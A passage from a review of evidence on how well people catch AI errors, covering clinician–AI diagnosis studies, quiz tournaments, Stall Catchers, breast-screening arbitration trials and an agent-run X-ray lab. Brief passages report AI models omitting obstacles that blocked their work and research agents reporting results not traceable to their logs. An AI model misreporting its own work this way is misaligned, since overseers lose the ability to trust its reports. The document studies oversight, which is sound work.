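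Medical data allow a more direct test. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers published how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred, which is enough to work out how clinicians handled the cases where only one side was right. All figures are percentages:

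| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer when only they were right | Adopted AI's answer when only it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 91 | 16 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 37 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 85 | 34 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 34 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 64 | 77 |
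| Spinal fractures | 79 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 81 |

The teams beat their better member in exactly the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, as expected from the meta-analysis. But clinicians who were more accurate alone were not always more discerning. The clinicians assessing colitis were the most accurate alone, but their last two rates add up to little more than 110%, where 100% would mean no discernment. The clinicians reading heart traces were right only 59% of the time alone, but the same two rates add up to 127%.

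In the four studies where teams did worse than the AI, the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that the teams lost mainly because clinicians overruled the AI too often. When clinicians overruled it, they were wrong between 51% and 61% of the time. When their own answers were wrong and the AI's were correct, they adopted the AI's answer at most 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct its errors. But clinicians kept at least 85% of their own correct answers when the AI disagreed, so they were not deferring too much.

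It is unclear how far this extends to working hospitals. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, and clinicians showed the most discernment in the two that used real systems, on colorectal lesions and spinal fractures. The spinal study is small, with 288 readings. All seven studies asked clinicians to answer first, which may have made them more reluctant to change their answers.

### What participants had a chance to learn

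In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues searched the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for anything that would help people learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

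Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw the AI's explanations. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, teams did better than their better member (0.30), but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn to verify how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never see the outcome cannot find out which explanations to distrust. Their interpretation would also mean that the 2024 meta-analysis's finding on explanations averages over a harmful use and a possibly helpful one. If the effect is real, people probably learned more about the AI than about the task, because 30 cases is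 very little practice at reading scans or spotting fake reviews.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Only 24 of the 370 results come from combining explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. Researchers who give feedback may differ in other ways, such as choosing tasks that people can learn quickly. Berger and colleagues accounted for each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the effect never changed. That makes some confounders less likely but does not replace an experiment, and they describe their results as correlational.

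### Quiz players who knew less than their AIs

People can also be much weaker than the AI and still improve on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players in nine teams competed alongside 16 AI agents. Each team had up to three people and two AIs, which it picked from a pool before play. On the bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

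| Bonus questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| The players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on every question | 77.6% |
| At least one correct answer from the players or AIs | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams scored higher than they would have by picking the right answer whenever either of their two AIs had it, and about as high as if they had picked it whenever anyone on the team had it. Their final score can exceed 81.2% because discussion sometimes produced a correct answer that nobody had started with.

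The players contributed little knowledge that the AIs lacked. Counting the players' own answers raises the share of questions with a correct answer available by only 3.6 points, from 77.6% to 81.2%. Always picking the right AI would score 18 points higher than picking one at random, so most of the benefit came from choosing well between the AIs.

People could do this partly because recognising a right answer is often easier than coming up with it. One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87%. Boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9, so anyone who can find number 7 can see which AI is right, whatever the confidence scores. When the AIs disagreed, players ended up with the right answer about nine times in ten if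 they relied on their own knowledge to choose, but only about half the time if they relied on confidence scores. Both figures leave out questions on which nobody had the right answer.

The players also tended to recognize when they didn't know the answer. On about half the questions they had no answer or were unsure of it, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. When they started with the right answer, they kept it 98% of the time. People judging the fake reviews, by contrast, had little way of knowing which of their judgements were guesses.

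Having two AIs also helped. When both gave the same correct answer, players switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed. The second AI could also do harm. In the 31 cases where players were wrong and only one of the AIs agreed with them, while the other had the right answer, players missed that answer 64.5% of the time.

Finally, players saw how the AIs performed as the tournament went on. When the two AIs disagreed, players' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. That fits the argument about feedback, although the tournament was not an experiment on feedback either.

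The setting favoured the teams because the organisers had questions written so that people and AIs would struggle with different things, and the players were motivated enthusiasts on familiar ground. The individual AIs ranged from about 30% to 80% accuracy, so the best one alone may have come close to the teams' 81.7%. The result is strong evidence that weaker people can choose well between AI answers, but less so that they beat the best AI in the pool.

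### How far ability at the task predicts useful oversight

The best evidence on whether more able people work better with AI compares people doing the same tasks. Riedl and Weidmann estimated the ability, alone and with the AI, of each of the 667 people who discussed questions with a language model. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together exactly. It was 0.64 among people whose solo ability they could measure more precisely. The people who were best alone were therefore likely, but far from certain, to be among the best with the AI. Solo ability also made about half as much difference once people worked with the AI.

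These people were using a chatbot to find answers, which is not quite the same as catching its errors. In the separate data on people who saw an AI's answer but could not discuss it, Riedl and Weidmann found that people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgement was. Two reviewers with equally good judgement could therefore get quite different results, and which did better would depend on how often the AI was wrong.

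The quiz tournaments give mixed evidence on the same point. In the main analysis, teams that were better at answering questions were not better at using the AIs. Middling teams best balanced keeping their own answers with accepting the AIs' answers, while one strong team kept its own wrong answers too often and one weak team gave up right ones. But an appendix describes the more skilled players as better calibrated than the less skilled. With only nine teams, both findings are uncertain. In another part of the game, AIs could answer on their own unless their team muted them. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting their AIs, but one strong team muted its AIs too much and lost points they would have won.

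Reviewers do seem to need some ability at the task. People who were close to guessing on the hotel reviews could not improve on the AI, and the quiz players needed years of general knowledge to see which answer fitted the clues. But the quiz players did not need to be as good as the AI, or able to produce the answer themselves. How much ability a reviewer needs probably depends on how easy an answer is to check. If so, a reviewer weaker than the AI could still help judge a region it has marked on a mammogram, but would be less help with a cancer it had missed.

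Beyond that minimum, a high unaided score does not reliably predict who will oversee an AI well. The clinicians who assessed colitis were right 83% of the time alone, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its answer only a third of the time. An organisation choosing reviewers would learn more by testing candidates with the AI they will oversee, including on cases it gets wrong.

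## The skills that catching AI errors draws on

Catching an AI's errors takes several skills, and a reviewer can have some without the others. There is at least some evidence for six of them. People can acquire some of the six only by learning the task itself, but others have surprisingly little to do with the task.

### Judging the cases the AI gets wrong

Reviewers can only guess when to overrule an AI if they lack sound judgement of their own on the cases it gets wrong. An organisation can test this judgement by having reviewers judge a mix of past cases the AI got right and wrong, without seeing its answers.

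*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared strong and weak players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and reporting whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The 58 players each judged 40 clips alone, did a practice round with an AI in which they learned the correct answer after every clip, and then judged 40 more clips with the AI but without being shown the answers. The researchers simulated the AI so that exactly 75% of its recommendations were right. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from how often players agreed with the AI.

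| Accuracy | Weakest 16 players | Middle 33 | Strongest 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| With the AI | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| With the AI, when it was right | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| With the AI, when it was wrong | 36% | 60% | 80% |

The strongest players rejected about 80% of the wrong recommendations, more than twice the rate of the weakest. The comparison between bird photographs and hotel reviews could not reveal this difference. Without the AI, the weakest players were close to guessing. They gained the most overall by following the AI, but still finished 8 points behind it.

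The strongest players caught most of the AI's errors but scored the same with it as without it. If the clips the AI got wrong were no harder than the rest, seeing its answers lowered even these players' scores on those clips by about 8 points, which they made up on the other clips. There were only nine of these players. They were also better than the AI to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how experts would do with an AI that is better than they are.

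The kind of error the AI makes also matters. Alone, the players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues gave different players different versions of the AI, all equally accurate. One version caught nearly every stall but often reported stalls in flowing vessels, and players rejected 68% of its wrong recommendations. Another rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost half the stalls, and players rejected only 48% of its wrong recommendations. In the middle group, 6 of the 8 players with the false-alarm version outscored the AI, compared with 5 of the 13 whose version missed stalls and 2 of the 12 whose version made both errors equally often. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that a reviewer needs to be good at the cases the AI gets wrong and can be mediocre on the rest.

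People can also lose this skill because the AI improves, even if they get no worse themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and others in which people chatting with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the teams' success may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That works only while people know things the model does not, an advantage that Recchia and colleagues expect to shrink as models grow more capable.

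### Knowing where this AI fails

Reviewers who know which AI answers to distrust can check those more closely. The obvious way to test this knowledge is to ask them what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, then compare their responses with its record.

Inkpen and colleagues asked players which type of error the AI made more often, after they had worked through 80 clips with it, half of them with the correct answers shown. In two versions of the AI, 9 of every 10 errors were of the same type. Of the 33 players with those versions who answered the question, only 9 named the right type, and another 21 thought the AI erred equally on flowing and stalled vessels. Players with the false-alarm version still did well at rejecting its errors, presumably because they could see that the blood was flowing.

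Telling people about an AI's weaknesses may help if they are slow to work them out. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that doing so improved performance in a task where operators steer a changing process with advice from an AI (*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*). A review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), describes similar results for revealing an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Whether people form an accurate picture of the AI depends partly on how simple this boundary is and how random the errors are. For example, people can use a rule such as "it misses stalls", but they have no such rule to learn when an AI fails on a scattered 5% of cases.

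More general teaching may also help. In *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, Pinski (2024) reports an image-classification experiment in which training in AI literacy improved both people's decisions about which images to leave to the AI and their results. The finding applies only partly to reviewers, because finding an error in an answer the AI has already given is a different task from deciding whether to give it the case.

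Image interpretation is a good place to look for errors in current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks ranging from reading text in images to tracking objects.

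Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had already failed it. The 73% therefore describes how models fail on questions chosen to make them fail, not the share of visual errors in ordinary work. It also doesn't show whether a radiologist sees more in a mammogram than a specialised AI does.

They also found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer all four prompts in a set of close variants correctly on every try. A reviewer who sees the AI succeed on a few examples may well be wrong to conclude that it can handle that kind of case.

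Knowledge of an AI's weaknesses also goes out of date. The web page for SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to describe it as a test on which human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models. Its makers have now crossed out those words, along with the claim that nine ordinary people's score of 83.7% beat every model tested. A reviewer trained on last year's weaknesses might now overrule the AI on tasks where it has become reliable.

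### Knowing when one is likely to be right

Reviewers also need some self-knowledge. The term "good confidence" covers two different abilities, and a person can easily have one without the other.

Suppose two reviewers each get 7 of 10 cases right. The first says "70% sure" every time. This reviewer is perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right, but nobody could use that confidence to tell which three answers are wrong. The second says "95% sure" on the seven right answers and "80% sure" on the three wrong ones. This reviewer is badly overconfident, averaging about 90%, but anyone who knew their habits could pick out all three errors. The second reviewer's confidence is therefore far more useful for deciding when to defer to an AI.

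Testing for both requires reviewers to state their confidence before they see the AI's answer. An organisation can then measure calibration by comparing a reviewer's average confidence with their accuracy. It can measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing the reviewer's right answers with wrong ones and comparing the confidence in each, as Shi and colleagues did for Sonnet.

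People seem to be poor at judging their own ability. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and a more accurate AI share classification tasks. When the AI chose which cases to pass to the person, the pair outperformed the AI alone, even when the person was a weak performer. When people chose which cases to pass to the AI, there was no such gain. Participants appeared to appreciate the AI's help and consistently followed a sensible strategy, but they based their choices on mistaken estimates of their own ability.

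People can be poor judges of whether they know an answer when the subject is unfamiliar. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Before any help from an AI, they got 55% right, where guessing would give 50%. On the questions where they thought they were doing better than guessing, they got 60% right.

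Knowing when one is unsure helps only if the AI is better on those cases. Nineteen Stall Catchers players said they followed the AI when they could not decide. Nine of them were in the middle group. Four of these nine had the false-alarm version, and all four ended up more accurate than the AI because it was good at identifying stalls, where they were weak. The other five had an AI that made both kinds of error equally often, and four of them did worse than they had alone.

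Using an AI can distort people's confidence too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises work by Shaw and Nave on what they call cognitive surrender, where people accepted an AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and reported higher confidence even after the AI had erred. A reviewer's stated confidence after seeing the AI's answer may therefore mostly reflect how sure the AI sounded.

An organisation that judges its reviewers by a single score for confidence can end up picking those who catch fewer AI errors. Recchia and colleagues scored participants' final probabilities with the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. Participants who had not read arguments for both possible answers got a better Brier score than those who had, though they were worse at spotting the AI's errors. They mostly deferred to an AI that was right 75% of the time,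 and high confidence in such an AI scores well on average.

### Checking evidence instead of how convincing an answer sounds

A wrong answer from a language model usually comes with reasons, and most of them may be true, so the useful check is one that would give a different result if the answer were wrong.

One question in the second study by Recchia and colleagues shows how easily people can check the wrong part of an AI's answer. It asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed by one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other, so people could only check which was better by looking up those two words. GPT-4's answer went through the whole sentence, including the opening words, which both versions shared. Someone who looked up the opening words would find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly and might trust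 it more, even though those words had no bearing on which sentence was better.

In that study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, while GPT-4 on its own was right 75% of the time. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for verifying its answer, but this did not help. For the Lojban question, the list put the two decisive words at the top but also suggested checking the shared ones. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert.

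Ten other people researched the same questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small and was not part of the randomised comparison, but the spread suggests that people differ greatly in how well they can research an unfamiliar question, and that this skill could be worth more than the AI's answer.

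An AI can make its errors easier to catch by showing people something they can check. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes two visual inspection experiments, one in medicine and one in which electronics factory workers made 9,600 assessments. Participants who saw the AI's prediction with a heatmap of the parts of the image behind it did better than those who saw only the prediction. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no reliable difference on average, possibly because many of them give people nothing to check. A factory worker can inspect a highlighted spot for a defect, but a list of factors that raised a risk score only tells the reader how the AI reached that score.

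Cross-examining the AI sometimes works even for people who know nothing about the subject. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each participant had four questions and could cross-examine GPT-3.5, a chatbot whose initial answer to one of them was wrong. Participants overcame the wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 40 of the 72, they had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had given the right answer when questioned. People would have far fewer clues if a newer model was wrong but consistent, or if a model was trying to deceive them.

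#### Noticing what an AI left out

Omissions are harder to catch because they give the reader no statement to question. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A reader of the final report would therefore think the work was finished.

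The remedy is to examine the record of how the AI produced the report. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies of AI systems that do research. Luo and others found that failures were often hard to detect from the finished manuscript, but that auditors detected them much more effectively with the full logs and code. Kim and others found that most papers written by leading AI agents reported results that could not be traced to the agents' logs.

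Reading logs takes time, and reviewers have to know what should be there. An experienced accountant notices a missing bank statement because they expect one. An organisation could test reviewers for this skill by removing an important fact from some of the AI's reports and counting how many reviewers ask about it.

### Holding to a sound judgement

A reviewer may work out the right answer and then drop it when the AI confidently gives a wrong one. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their right answer in such cases.

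Recchia and colleagues recorded people's confidence before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they read it, and after they researched the question online. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong. Later participants were offered a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. The researchers attribute this rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants started out believing that GPT-4 was probably right, and any true detail in its answer could strengthen that belief.

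These people did not necessarily lack firmness. Unaided, they were right only slightly more than half the time, so few of them had a sound judgement to defend. People seem to keep to their judgement reasonably well when it is sound. The clinicians whose data Campagner and colleagues analysed had expertise, and they mostly kept their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

Experts can also be sceptical of AI advice for the wrong reasons. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and others in which doctors judged advice about chest X-rays. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but doctors with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Reacting to the label doesn't help anyone catch an AI's errors, because it lowers trust in good advice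 as much as in bad.

Reading an argument for the other side seemed to help. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the chatbot's best case for each of the two possible answers before talking to it. The conversation then raised the odds they gave to the AI's preferred answer roughly threefold, compared with fivefold for the other participants. They were also right more often when the AI was wrong, though this result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Across all questions, they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI's 75%.

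This appears to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that showing people a list of possible answers, each with an argument, made them do much worse when the AI was wrong. But Shi and colleagues compared those people with others who had no AI, whereas everyone in the study by Recchia and colleagues had one to talk to. Both results could be true if arguments for several answers undo some of the harm of consulting an AI but still leave people worse at spotting its errors than if they had never consulted it. Showing reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict might avoid more of the harm.

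### Saying what would count as correct

Even when software can check an AI's work completely, people still have to make sure that it checked the right thing. In mathematics, for example, AI systems now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a program verifies every step, so nobody needs to search the proof for mistakes. But the program cannot verify that the formal statement means what the person had in mind.

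The theorem an AI proves and the one a reader needs may differ by a single condition. In September 2026, Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for the case with no outside force, according to Terence Tao. A proof checker would accept either proof, but it doesn't check which theorem the reader needed. To notice a mismatch, the reader has to understand the question but doesn't have to be able to find the proof or even follow it.

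Outside mathematics, even the answer key can be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of very hard questions for AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Anyone who graded an AI against that key would have marked some correct answers as errors. Finding the wrong entries took people who could reason about the physics, not just compare two answers.

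None of the experiments here tested this skill directly, by giving reviewers a set of task descriptions, some of them subtly wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they caught before the AI began. The closest evidence is a detailed record of how one scientist worked.

#### One scientist and a team of agents

Luthra and colleagues followed a scientist through three X-ray experiments, totalling more than 50 hours, on films of tiny particles at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead AI agent took instructions in plain English and directed other agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Afterwards, another AI system used the complete logs to identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error.

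The lead agent introduced about half of the errors and caught many of its own. Errors caught by another participant are more relevant to oversight. In the first and third experiments, 18% of all corrections came from the scientist catching another participant's error, and the lead agent's share was about the same. In the second experiment, the scientist's share was 8% and the lead agent's was 25%. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text in the logs.

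Most of the errors the scientist caught were visible in the plots. In one case, the smallest step between measurements should have been 0.01 mm. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw that the points on the map still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and corrected the faulty code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one of the two particle arrangements in the sample, and that the software was reporting orientations where the data had no valid peak. The agents had the code and the logs in each case, but the scientist recognised the problem from knowing what a sensible result should look like.

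The agents also caught the scientist's errors, mostly slips such as the wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten.

The record is limited to one scientist and to errors that someone noticed, so the number of unnoticed errors is unknown. An AI also did the labelling. A person who rechecked samples of its reconstructed chains of events confirmed between 62% and 86% of them, depending on the sample.

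### How much of the task a reviewer has to be able to do

Setting up an experiment like the one at Brookhaven normally takes three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimisation. At Brookhaven, one scientist supervised all three kinds of work and personally fixed only one error, in the link between the agents and the instrument. The scientist did not need to be able to write the agents' code, but did need to understand the physics to recognise an impossible orientation. Scientists have so far gained that understanding largely by doing such experiments themselves. This study cannot show whether someone could gain it by supervising agents from the start, a question Bainbridge raised.

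Judging cases that are hard for the AI requires the most skill at the task, but only for the part where the AI fails. Dismissing false alarms may take only some of that skill, while finding what the AI missed is close to doing the whole job.

Knowing where an AI fails requires the least skill at the task itself. An organisation can compile a record of the AI's errors and teach it to people who could not do the task, although someone must first establish which answers were wrong. Self-knowledge also seems partly separate from skill at the task. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, weak performers were useful once the AI chose their cases for them, so software might make up for some of the self-knowledge people lack.

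Firmness in the face of an AI's advice is probably not worth training by itself. Six Stall Catchers players, all from the middle group, said they ignored the AI, and four of them became less accurate.

How these skills depend on one another is mostly guesswork, because none of these experiments measured all six in the same people. The best Stall Catchers players may have rejected more bad advice because they saw the vessels more clearly, because they knew when to trust their own judgment, or both. The first explanation would call for more practice at reading clips, and the second for feedback on players' confidence.

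## What breast screening shows about double reading and arbitration with AI

An arbitrator in breast screening needs several of these skills at once, and researchers can check the arbitrator's decisions years later against the cancers diagnosed by then. Hospitals and researchers have tried at least four ways of combining readers with an AI.

### Four arrangements and the work they leave to people

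In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI scored every examination from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots, and readers could ask for a consensus discussion. The trial sorted examinations by the AI's suspicion score, whereas a rule that researchers have tried on Dutch screening data sorts them by the AI's uncertainty.

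An AI can also replace the second reader, as in the study by Warren and colleagues. In that study, arbitrators looked at the new images, and any from the previous round, before they saw the AI's boxes and the first reader's notes. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the UK's EDITH trial is testing AI as the second reader with 700,000 women at 30 sites. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

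In a third arrangement, the AI reads first and one radiologist reviews its marks. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past mammograms from 220 women. The radiologist could accept or dismiss the AI's marks or add new ones, and made the final decision.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, an Aberdeen study in which the original readers worked without seeing the AI's opinion. A senior panel then reviewed the women whom the readers had cleared but the AI had not. This extra read raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11%. The researchers also simulated combining the extra read with using the AI in place of the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was clear. This combination would have cut reading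 by up to 31% and still found 10% more cancers than ordinary double reading.

The arrangements differ in who is left to correct each kind of AI error:

| Arrangement | Who can find a cancer the AI misses | Who can reject its false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI sorts and marks | Usually one reader | Usually two readers |
| AI replaces the second reader | The first reader, if the arbitrators agree | The arbitrators |
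| AI reads first | The only human reader | The same person |
| AI reads last | The two original readers | A panel of senior readers |

### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final result of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group. Specificity was 98.5% in both. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and reports that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. This reduction implies about one examination in nine still had two readers.

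The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20%, and they did. MASAI is therefore good evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading by almost half without missing many more cancers.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Two randomly chosen groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Some of that difference may be luck. The rest would be cancers that, in the control group, had not surfaced by the end of follow-up or never would have. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers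 as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78%, so most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening.

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, so its result is little evidence of how skilled the radiologists were. They might have found more cancers because the AI's marks drew their attention to the right place, because two people read the most suspicious images with particular care, or both. The trial did not record what each radiologist would have decided without the AI, and it had no group of women whose images were read by the AI alone. Without those two figures, we cannot calculate a selection rate or tell whether the radiologists caught any of the AI's errors. The good result could have come from excellent reviewers or from ordinary ones who mostly followed a good AI.

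AI-STREAM is a newer study from Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support and recalled about as many women as without it.

### How arbitration cancelled the AI's early detections

Arbitration leaves a record of individual decisions to overrule an AI. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which covered 45,602 women, 22 readers worked in pairs and arbitrated the cases twice, once with the opinions of the two original readers and once with the AI in place of the second reader. The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round.

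Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader between them had flagged 32.4% of the women who went on to have interval cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still down for recall. Specificity rose from 88.2% to 96.8%. These are the approximate numbers of women that the published percentages imply:

| Women flagged or recalled | AI and first reader, before arbitration | AI and first reader, after arbitration | Two human readers, after arbitration |
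|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 349 | 325 | 326 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 44 | 12 | 8 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 80 | 19 | 13 |
| Healthy women (44,879) | 5,300 | 1,400 | 1,600 |

Arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but also dismissed about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of 33 to 1. Among the women the arbitrators did recall, the ratio was only about 4 to 1, so they were mostly dismissing the right cases. But arbitration also removed nearly all of the AI's apparent advantage of finding many cancers up to three years early. After arbitration, the AI version had found only 9 more cancers than the version with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

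Arbitrations also rose with AI, by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% respectively, because the AI did so many of the initial reads.

#### How many of these cancers a better arbitrator could have saved

The AI had recalled 93 of the 117 women, and the first reader alone must have flagged the other 24 or so. Of the 93, 13 had cancers that the original screening found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next round. Experts had established where the cancer was in 84 of them:

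| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 women with only a wrong mark, an arbitrator who judged the marked spot harmless was right about that spot. Some of these recalls were probably luck, because an AI that flags 7% of healthy women (3,124 here) will also flag about 7% of women whose cancer does not show yet. That would be about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar pattern in another set of 46 interval cancers, where the AI marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11.

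That leaves 48 women whose cancers the AI had marked correctly, so better arbitration could have caught at most about 48 more cancers. The true number is probably lower, because some correctly marked cancers may have shown nothing a person could recognise. When radiologists reviewed the 46 interval cancers knowing the outcome, they judged that 39% had been missed outright or had shown significant signs. If the same share applied here, about 19 of the 48 women had signs that arbitrators could have recognised. The share is probably higher for cancers that an AI has marked, so a fair guess is between 19 and 48. Catching even 19 more would have tripled the AI version's lead over two human readers.

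To catch these cancers, an arbitrator would have to distinguish them from the AI's false alarms, not just accept more of its recalls. The pairs dismissed the AI's recall for 2,307 healthy women, or 48 for each woman with a correctly marked cancer.

The arbitrators seem to have been unable to do that. They dismissed 80 of the AI's roughly 105 flags on interval and next-round cancers, or 76%, and 74% of its flags on healthy women. By Riedl and Weidmann's test of discernment, they did no better than chance on cancers that had not yet been found. On cancers found at the original screening, they dismissed only 13 of more than 300 flags, partly because the first reader had usually flagged those cancers too and the arbitrators could see the notes. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the arbitrators could recognize a correct flag mostly when human readers could see the cancer themselves.

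### Whether arbitrators dismiss the AI too readily

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, let researchers compare how a panel treats an AI and a colleague. Two radiologists and an AI each judged the mammograms, and a consensus panel discussed any that one of them flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results that Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2025. The last column multiplies the other two:

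| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
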